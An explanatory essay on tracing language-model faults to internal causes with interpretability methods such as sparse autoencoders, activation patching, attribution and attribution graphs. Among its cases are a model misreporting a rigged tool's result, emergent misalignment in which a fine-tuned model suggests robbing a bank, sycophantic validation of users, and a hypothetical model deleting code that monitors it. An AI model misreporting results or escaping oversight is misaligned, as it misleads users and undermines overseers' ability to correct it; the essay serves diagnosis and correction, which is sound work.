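# Tracing misbehaviour in large language models to its internal causes, and correcting it there

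## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to a cause?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text and writes its replies one small piece at a time. Engineers choose how the network learns, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following, so engineers can't trace strange behaviour to a line of code. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how computations inside such networks produce behaviour. One practical use is diagnosis, in which an investigator starts from an anomaly (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended or expected) and works back to its cause, hoping to correct it without changing the rest of the model.

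Anthropic found a good example while testing its model Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Earlier versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model replied in Russian to a message written in English by someone in distress who was drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room.

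The easiest place to look for a cause is the prompt, where the mention of vodka is the obvious candidate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) changed "vodka" to "champagne" and still got a Russian reply. A cause may also lie in the model's internal computation. The researchers found that an internal representation of Russia became active at the word "next", several words before the vodka appears. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the model represented the coming language long before it wrote a word of it. This pattern led them to suspect a cause in the training that had formed the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its computations. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English and left the matching responses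 untranslated, and they later found training data of this kind.

These explanations can all be true at once. Training shaped the weights, the weights turned this prompt into a representation of Russian, and that representation presumably led to the reply. But the remedy depends on which of them an investigator can establish. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* imagines a model that deletes the code monitoring it. A simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough if the model was clumsily trying to speed up a program, but a model that was deliberately escaping oversight would find a way round it.

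### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically thousands of numbers long. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers the model computes while processing the text are its activations.

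Each layer makes two additions to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention term moves information between positions and is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Each head computes a "query" vector for the current position and compares it with a "key" vector for every position available to it. In a model that generates text from left to right, these are the current position and earlier ones. The comparisons give weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to add a weighted sum of the positions' "value" vectors to the stream.

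The MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result back to the original size. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. So the Russian reply began at a single position, where Russian tokens scored high enough for the software to pick one of them.

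Because every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the initial vector plus the output of every attention head and MLP block:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Tracing relies on being able to remove one term, or replace it with its value from a different prompt, and see how the output changes. But later layers use the output of earlier ones, so removing one term usually changes several others.

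### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Attention heads and neurons are easy to test separately but often hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in attention heads. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that represent recognisable concepts. A model may have many more features than its activation vectors have dimensions, an idea known as superposition.

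A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give its two steps:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $a$ in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of $x$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of $a$ gives its strength. The SAE is trained to reconstruct $x$ accurately using few features. People, or another model, then label a feature by looking at the text that activates it and the tokens it promotes. Anthropic's "Russia" feature came from an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through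 the model, and the tokens it most directly promoted included "Russia" and "Moscow".

A feature or head seldom produces a behaviour by itself. Researchers can draw the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are components or features, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. A circuit is a set of these nodes and edges that together produce a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse part of the graph that recovers most of the model's performance on a task. They point out that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they draw the graph, select the edges and score the outcome. It also depends on the inputs. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a capability across a whole dataset, while others look for the circuit behind one answer to one prompt. An incident usually supplies a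 single prompt, so finding out whether the same circuit operates on other prompts takes further work.

### A component can be active without being the cause

A second fault in Claude Opus 4.6 shows how easy it is to identify the wrong cause. Anthropic's testers gave the model a problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491, as though the tool had returned it. An early look at the SAE features revealed several related to deception, which suggested that the model was lying on purpose.

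The researchers then built an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced one another and the output on that prompt. It showed two competing pathways. One ran from the tool's result and promoted 492. The other, which was stronger, ran from an answer the model had computed while reading the question, before the tool ran. The deception features first became active on tokens after the model had written 491, so they can't have caused that answer, because information in a transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Anthropic interprets them as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy afterwards. Attribution graphs rely on gradient-based estimates, so this one makes the innocent explanation much more likely but doesn't quite prove it. Suppressing the deception features would probably not have corrected the report.

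Arad and colleagues found the same gap between what activates a feature and how it affects the output in controlled tests on Gemma 2, Google's family of open models. A feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect on the model's writing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 showed the reverse pattern. The tokens that activated it most did not overlap with the "hair" tokens it promoted, yet amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Features that scored high on both detecting a concept and steering the output were rare. An investigator who collects every feature active during an anomaly will therefore gather many that only detect something in the text.

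OpenAI similarly notes that the features whose activity differs most between a faulty model and a healthy one do not necessarily cause the fault.

### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

To establish a cause, the investigator has to intervene. For example, a competent model should continue the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Suppose the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is +4 for this prompt and −4 for the corrupted prompt "The key to the cabinet" (both numbers are invented). The investigator suspects that a particular attention head carries the subject's number, singular or plural, to the final position.

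We can test whether the head is necessary by running the plural prompt with the head's activation replaced by its value from the singular prompt. If the gap falls from +4 to around −3, the original activation was necessary for the plural verb. We can test whether it is sufficient by running the singular prompt with the head's activation from the plural one. If the gap rises from −4 to around +3, that activation is enough to produce the plural verb when the rest of the model is running normally. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies much the same standard to subject–verb agreement, counting a component as sufficient if intervening on it has about the same effect as swapping the subject itself between singular and plural.

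The two tests can disagree. Suppose two heads carry the subject's number and later layers need only one. Corrupting just one head leaves the gap at +4, so neither is necessary, but restoring either is sufficient. Someone who disabled heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. If later layers need both, each head is necessary and neither is sufficient.

Faithfulness extends the sufficiency test to a whole circuit. It measures how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces when everything outside it is disabled or corrupted. A common form puts the result on a scale from the corrupted model to the intact one:

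$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

Here $m$ is the gap. If the circuit alone gives +3.2, its faithfulness is (3.2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.9. *Query Circuits* (2025) also scores the complement, which is everything except the circuit. If the circuit is necessary, the complement should score about the same as a random circuit.

These measures can differ widely in real models, where a short list of edges can be enough to break a behaviour but leave out most of what produces it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how four models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters, process the distinction between animate and inanimate things. Corrupting the 20 highest-ranked edges cut faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, but the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour were often large.

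### The links of an audit trail

An audit trail is a recorded chain of tested causal links from a behaviour back to internal components and, where possible, to training data. A complete one has seven links:

1. **Reproduce the behaviour.** Run the prompt repeatedly and record how often the anomaly appears. CHIVE, an automated pipeline from Anthropic, samples 30 responses per prompt, then runs 5 to 15 experiments that edit the prompt and sample again.
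2. **Locate candidate components.** Rank the heads, neurons or features that might matter.
3. **Test them by intervention.** Check necessity and sufficiency, and record what replaced each activation, since zero, an average and a value from another prompt can give different results.
4. **Connect them.** Establish which components act through which others, and measure the faithfulness of the resulting circuit.
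5. **Trace their origin.** Look for the training data or training stage that produced them.
6. **Correct the cause.** Change the data, the weights or the activations.
7. **Retest.** Run the original prompt, variants of it and unrelated tasks.

In practice, people return to the second link when a test at the third fails. Published investigations tend to have stronger evidence for some links than for others. In the Russian case, the evidence about the internals is observational, showing that a representation appeared early and persisted. An intervention would have been to suppress the Russia feature and check whether the reply came out in English. The malformed training data fits the fault very well, and retraining without it would directly test whether it was the cause. For the rigged tool, Anthropic traced the competing pathways but gave no origin in training.

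### What a replay needs

To trace a behaviour to its cause, an investigator must be able to run the event again, so the record has to identify the exact weights and not just the model's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cited instructions from "Jones Foods", a fictional company from an earlier safety experiment, in response to a prompt that never mentioned the company. The final version no longer did this when given the same prompt, although Anthropic had made no change aimed at the problem.

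It also needs the full context: the system prompt, every earlier turn and every tool output. If someone repeated the 491 test with a working tool, the tool would return 491 and there would be no conflict to study. It needs the sampling settings too, especially the random seed and the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one.

At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, yet repeated runs often produce different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences to rounding. In computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, so the order of addition matters. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the server, and batch size can change the order of addition. When two tokens are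 nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. In the company's experiment, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 outputs matched.

Hardware and number format can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size at temperature zero. Accuracy scores were almost perfectly reproducible with 32-bit numbers but substantially unstable with BF16, a widely used 16-bit format. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a partial remedy for differences between formats. It adds under 4% to running time in small batches but doesn't guarantee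 identical outputs. A careful record therefore includes the hardware, software version, number format and, where the operator can recover it, the batch size.

An investigator can avoid part of the problem by feeding the recorded reply back through the model instead of generating a new one. The text is then fixed, and the activations at each token should match the originals apart from small rounding differences, so the investigator can inspect the position where the reply switched to Russian. Testing a correction requires new replies, because a correction is supposed to change the text. The sensible measure is the rate of replies in Russian with and without the intervention, using 30 new replies for each.

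## How do researchers find which components caused an output?

Once an investigator can replay an anomaly, they can look for the components that produced it. The most direct method is activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. It needs two prompts that differ only in the respect under study. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris". An experiment on this pair might go as follows:

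1. **Clean run.** Run the Colosseum prompt and save the activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the Louvre prompt and record the output.
3. **The swap.** Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered value.
4. **The metric.** Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Rome", then repeat the swap for the next component.

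*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) puts the result on the same scale as faithfulness, where 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery. Let $m$ be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If $m$ is +5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +1 after the swap (invented numbers), the recovery is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5.

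The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. A component that responds the same way to any landmark has the same activation for the Colosseum and the Louvre, so swapping that activation changes nothing. Comparing the English prompt with an Italian translation would pick out components that track the language. For Anthropic's Russian reply, a good second prompt would be a lightly edited version of the same message that reliably gets an answer in English.

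The choice of metric also affects the results. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust differences between logits more than probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But logit differences can mislead. A swap that only disrupted the model might raise $m$ from −3 to 0 by leaving neither city more likely than the other. This would count as a recovery of 0.375, although the swap carried no information about the Colosseum. Researchers can detect this mistake by checking the two logits separately.

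Even a genuine recovery doesn't show that the behaviour began at the patched component. In the clean run, a component in layer 20 received what earlier layers had computed about the Colosseum, so restoring its activation may restore the answer even if the decisive step happened in layer 5. Researchers usually start by patching the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then patch single heads, MLP blocks and neurons where they find an effect.

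### Causal tracing and the choice of corruption

In an influential use of this method, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching that they called causal tracing. They took prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle", and corrupted them by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. They then restored one internal state at a time.

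Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

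Zhang and Nanda repeated the search but replaced each subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. The clear peak in the middle layers mostly disappeared. Across the settings they tried, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. They suspect that noisy vectors differ so much from the model's normal inputs that some components stop working properly. In GPT-2 small, for instance, a head known to help detect a repeated name seemed to harm the model's performance when they used noise, but not when they swapped names. They recommend replacement, though they don't claim that the results from noise are illusory. An investigator who records in an audit trail that "the fault is in layer 15" should therefore also record how they corrupted the prompt.

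### Why testing every component costs too much

Each swap needs its own forward pass (a run of the model from input to output), which is manageable for a few hundred attention heads but not for neurons or features. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a hypothetical 100 runs per second, testing them all would take about ten months. Testing the two million features of a sparse autoencoder at the same speed would take about five and a half hours for one reply, even at a single token position. Most investigations also need many prompts, because an effect found on one may not appear on others.

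Researchers therefore use calculus to estimate each component's effect, and actually intervene only on a short list of components. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, derives such an estimate for features. It starts from mean ablation, which replaces a feature's contribution with its average value.

Let $a$ be the activation vector at one token and $d$ the feature's direction. The projection $u = a \cdot d$ measures how far the activation points in that direction, and $\bar{u}$ is its average over a large set of prompts. Let $L$ be the loss on a particular reply, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. If the feature helped to produce the reply, replacing $u$ with $\bar{u}$ should make the reply less probable and so raise the loss:

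$$\Delta L = L(\bar{u}) - L(u)$$

Computing this exactly takes a forward pass for every feature. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids these runs by treating the loss as a straight line near the current value:

$$L(\bar{u}) \approx L(u) + \frac{dL}{du}(\bar{u} - u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta L \approx -\frac{dL}{du}(u - \bar{u})$$

The right-hand side is the feature's attribution. Suppose the projection is 3, the average is 0.5 and the gradient $dL/du$ is −0.4. The predicted change in the loss is −(−0.4) × (3 − 0.5) = 1.0. Because the loss is a logarithm, an increase of 1.0 means the reply would become about 37% as probable as before.

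This saves computation because one backward pass, which works from the loss back towards the input, gives the gradient with respect to the whole activation vector at every token. The gradient for any one feature is the dot product of that gradient with the feature's direction, so each further feature adds only a little arithmetic.

Attribution patching applies the same formula to a swap between two prompts, using the value from the second prompt instead of the average. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component.

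### When the gradient misleads

The straight-line approximation works only if the gradient stays roughly constant between $u$ and $\bar{u}$. Suppose instead that the loss follows this curve, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

$$L(u) = 2\,[1 - \sigma(4(u - 1.5))]$$

The loss is close to 2 when the projection is low and close to 0 when it is high. At $u = 3$ the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of about −0.02, so attribution predicts that moving to the average of 0.5 would raise the loss by 0.05. The true increase is 1.96. The feature's effect is saturated at $u = 3$, so a small change barely changes the loss, and attribution makes an important feature look irrelevant.

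Integrated gradients correct the problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values:

| Projection | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.84 | −2.00 | −0.84 | −0.14 | −0.02 |

The average is −0.77, and multiplying by the distance of 2.5 gives a predicted increase of 1.92, very close to the truth.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply this idea to the connections between components. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the input vectors of the two prompts in five steps and takes the gradients at each blend, which gives scores for all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small at once. Moving each activation along its own path instead, as in the table, is much slower. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the time for the attention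 heads of an 8-billion-parameter model at about 25 GPU-days per task.

On subject–verb agreement, the connections selected by plain attribution patching reproduced none of GPT-2 small's behaviour until Hanna and colleagues included 1,000 of them. EAP-IG did far better because it gave a high score to an essential connection between the input and the first MLP block. Its total error wasn't always smaller, but it was better at identifying the few connections that mattered most. But on a task where the model must work out which of two people received something, the connections chosen by either method recovered only about 60% of the behaviour, while those chosen by real patching quickly recovered more than 80%.

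Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) deals with flat gradients in another way. It keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing a network's output among the parts that contributed to it. Most of these rules treat part of a nonlinear step as a constant.

SiLU, a function common in MLP blocks, multiplies its input $z$ by $\sigma(z)$. At $z = -1.28$ the output is at its minimum, −0.28, so the gradient is zero. Ordinary attribution therefore predicts that moving the input to zero would change nothing, but the output would rise by 0.28. RelP holds $\sigma(z)$ at its current value of 0.218 and uses it as the slope, which correctly predicts a rise of 1.28 × 0.218 = 0.28.

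RelP needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared its scores with the results of real patching on 100 pairs of prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it leaves out any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends.

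In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's subject–verb agreement almost perfectly. On a standard benchmark, they found RelP to be the most accurate attribution method. But Li and Subramani (2026) report in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that RelP often selects different components from EAP-IG.

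### Checking and correcting the estimates

Kramár and colleagues show that false negatives can also occur when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.1. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by just 10%, the total comes out as 0.01 instead of 0.1. To reduce this risk, they repeat the backward pass with a different layer's contribution blocked each time. For saturated attention, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after.

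They recommend ranking components by estimated effect, then actually patching them, starting from the top. This removes false positives, but a component whose effect is badly underestimated may rank too low for anyone to test. Zhang and Wang found such a component in GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated names. It ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by attribution, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold, so an investigator who tested only the top 20 would have missed it.

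Most of the error, they found, comes from the response of later layers and not from the component itself. They therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which measures how the gradient changes along the path of the swap:

$$\Delta M \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $M$ is the metric, $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The correction moved the misranked head up to 12th. On a name-prediction task in Llama 3.1 8B, the correction reduced the error for the five most important heads from 20% to 8%, and splitting the swap into five smaller steps reduced it to 4%. On factual questions, the error fell only from 53% to 49%, even with five steps. Attribution scores can still be badly wrong, so real patching remains necessary for any component that an explanation depends on.

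Patching a few components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observe that on a given prompt the estimates for many components are off in the same direction. They patch a small sample, take the median error and add it to all the remaining estimates. In Gemma 2 9B this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. When they instead learned each component's typical error from earlier prompts, the error in the estimates of components' average effects on factual questions fell by 75% to 79%.

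### Comparing a model before and after training

If a fault appeared after a particular round of training, researchers can also compare the model's internals with those of the model from before that round. Comparing two related models in this way is called model diffing. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

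Wang and colleagues ran the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal such behaviour. For each of the 2.1 million features in a sparse autoencoder, they compared the average activation in the two models and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then tested these by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the replies became incoherent. These tests left ten features that could make the original model misbehave and, when subtracted, make the retrained models behave better.

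The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over the misbehaviour but ranked only tenth by increase in activation. So a large increase is a useful reason to test a feature but a poor measure of its importance. For example, training on car advice presumably also strengthens features related to cars, which may have no part in the misbehaviour.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) arranges the comparison so that changes due only to the subject of the training data cancel out. The researchers take the 200 features with the largest increases in each subject area, then choose among them by hand, giving priority to those with labels such as manipulative language or mockery. This shortens the list, but a cause with an innocent-looking label could be dropped before anyone tests it.

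### OpenAI's latent-attribution study

Model diffing also requires a healthy model closely related to the faulty one, which an investigator may not have. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method selects features using the faulty model alone. It compares a bad reply with a good reply that the same model gave to the same prompt. For each feature (or latent, as OpenAI calls them), they compute the attribution for both replies and subtract:

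$$\delta_{\text{bad}} - \delta_{\text{good}} \approx -\left(\frac{dL_{\text{bad}}}{du} - \frac{dL_{\text{good}}}{du}\right)(u - \bar{u})$$

They measure activations only on the prompt, before the model writes its reply, so $u$ is the same for both replies and only the gradients differ. With the earlier values of 3 and 0.5, a gradient of −0.4 for the bad reply and +0.1 for the good one gives a difference of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. A feature that makes any fluent English reply more probable has much the same gradient for both, so its score is close to zero. Averaging over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of replies further reduces effects specific to one example.

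The researchers first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of replies and kept the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. Many of these features were obviously connected to the misalignment, since the tokens they promoted most included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan".

The features' labels were suggestive but proved little, and their scores were only estimates, so the researchers tested each feature separately by steering. They subtracted it from the misaligned model to see whether behaviour improved, and added it to a different, well-behaved model to see whether behaviour got worse. GPT-5 graded the new replies. Many of the 100 features changed the rate of misalignment by more than randomly chosen features typically did.

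Dupre la Tour and Mossing ran the same tests on the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one. Fewer of these could steer either model than of the 100 chosen by attribution, and their average effect was smaller. Attribution did better because it takes account of a feature's influence on the reply, which a difference in activation doesn't. The researchers expect the gap to widen when training is broader, because more features will then change for reasons unrelated to the misbehaviour.

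The second case was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers used 148 pairs of replies. Attribution again selected more features that could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. It promoted tokens such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", and the web text that activated it most was heated political argument. When Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with it, the replies became inflammatory and often violent in tone, so they named it the "provocative" feature. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list.

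This is surprising, because giving malicious advice and agreeing too readily with a user look like different faults. One explanation is that both draw on a shared tendency towards extreme, exaggerated writing. But a feature this general might also worsen a model's score on almost any test of bad behaviour, and two cases are too few to rule that out. Suppressing the feature would correct both faults if it is their shared cause, but might mostly change the model's tone if it only makes the writing more dramatic.

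### What caused a reply and what could have caused it

The gradient measures how much a reply's probability would change if someone increased a feature slightly. Attribution multiplies the gradient by how far the feature's activation was from its average, which estimates how much that difference affected the reply's probability. Ranking features by gradient alone doesn't measure this effect.

Suppose feature A has a gradient of −2.0 and an activation exactly at its average, while feature B has a gradient of −0.4 and an activation 2.5 above its average. Ranking by gradient puts A first, and A would be the better choice for steering the model towards this reply. But A's attribution is zero, because its activation was average when the model wrote the reply, while B's attribution is 1.0. An investigator who wants to know why the anomaly happened should start with B.

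For the same reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise computing attribution on replies that the model generated. Researchers can calculate a score for text that a person or another model wrote, but the faulty model never produced that text, so there is no behaviour of its own to explain.

Attribution also excludes anything that happens after the output. In Anthropic's rigged-tool test, the deception features that became active after the model answered 491 would score exactly zero for that answer.

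## How are those components joined into a circuit?

An investigator can't tell from a list of important features how they worked together. In Anthropic's rigged-tool test, for example, the explanation was that the features were connected in two competing pathways.

The best-known way to map such connections is the attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out Anthropic's method for building one, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. In one example, Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have reached the answer in two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

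### Replacing the MLP blocks

Sparse autoencoders describe the activations at one point in a model, but an MLP block lies between the features of one layer and those of the next. The block is nonlinear, so each feature's effect depends on what else is active. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the block's computation using a few active features. An investigator can then trace influence through those features instead of the block's neurons.

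In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the approximation of the MLP block's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training penalises both inaccurate outputs and the use of many features. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

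A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP block. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts, partly because errors in early layers affect later ones.

For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's approximation as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors used to normalise activations at their values from the original run. The result, called the local replacement model, produces exactly the same output as the original. But the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

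### Drawing the graph

With the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, one feature's direct influence on the input to another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

The activation of the source feature is $a_s$, and the weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all routes from source to target that don't pass through another feature. Their product is activation times gradient, which is exact within the local replacement model because these direct effects are linear.

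Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the token "Austin". It contributes 2.0. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term contributes 0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5, and "Texas" supplied more than half of it. (These numbers are invented.)

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output along every path. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges. If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 0.8 of the input to the output, the path has a strength of 0.24. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $\tilde{A}$,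 the total over paths of every length is:

$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I$$

Removing the nodes with little influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group features that play the same role into "supernodes". On a prompt that called for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, they merged three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts, because only the initial D mattered. They group features by hand because no automatic method worked well enough.

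The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". It also had a path that bypassed "Texas".

### Testing the graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested theirs by suppressing each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

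They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a version of the prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer.

Broader tests gave more mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and found that the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores. They also made identical changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An edge between nearby layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

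### When the graph gives no useful account

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples that were successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations later reviewed the method on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs. Several groups had reproduced many of the original findings in small open models. The reviewers gave no updated success rate, but reported that in many cases there were still too many error terms to trace the important circuits.

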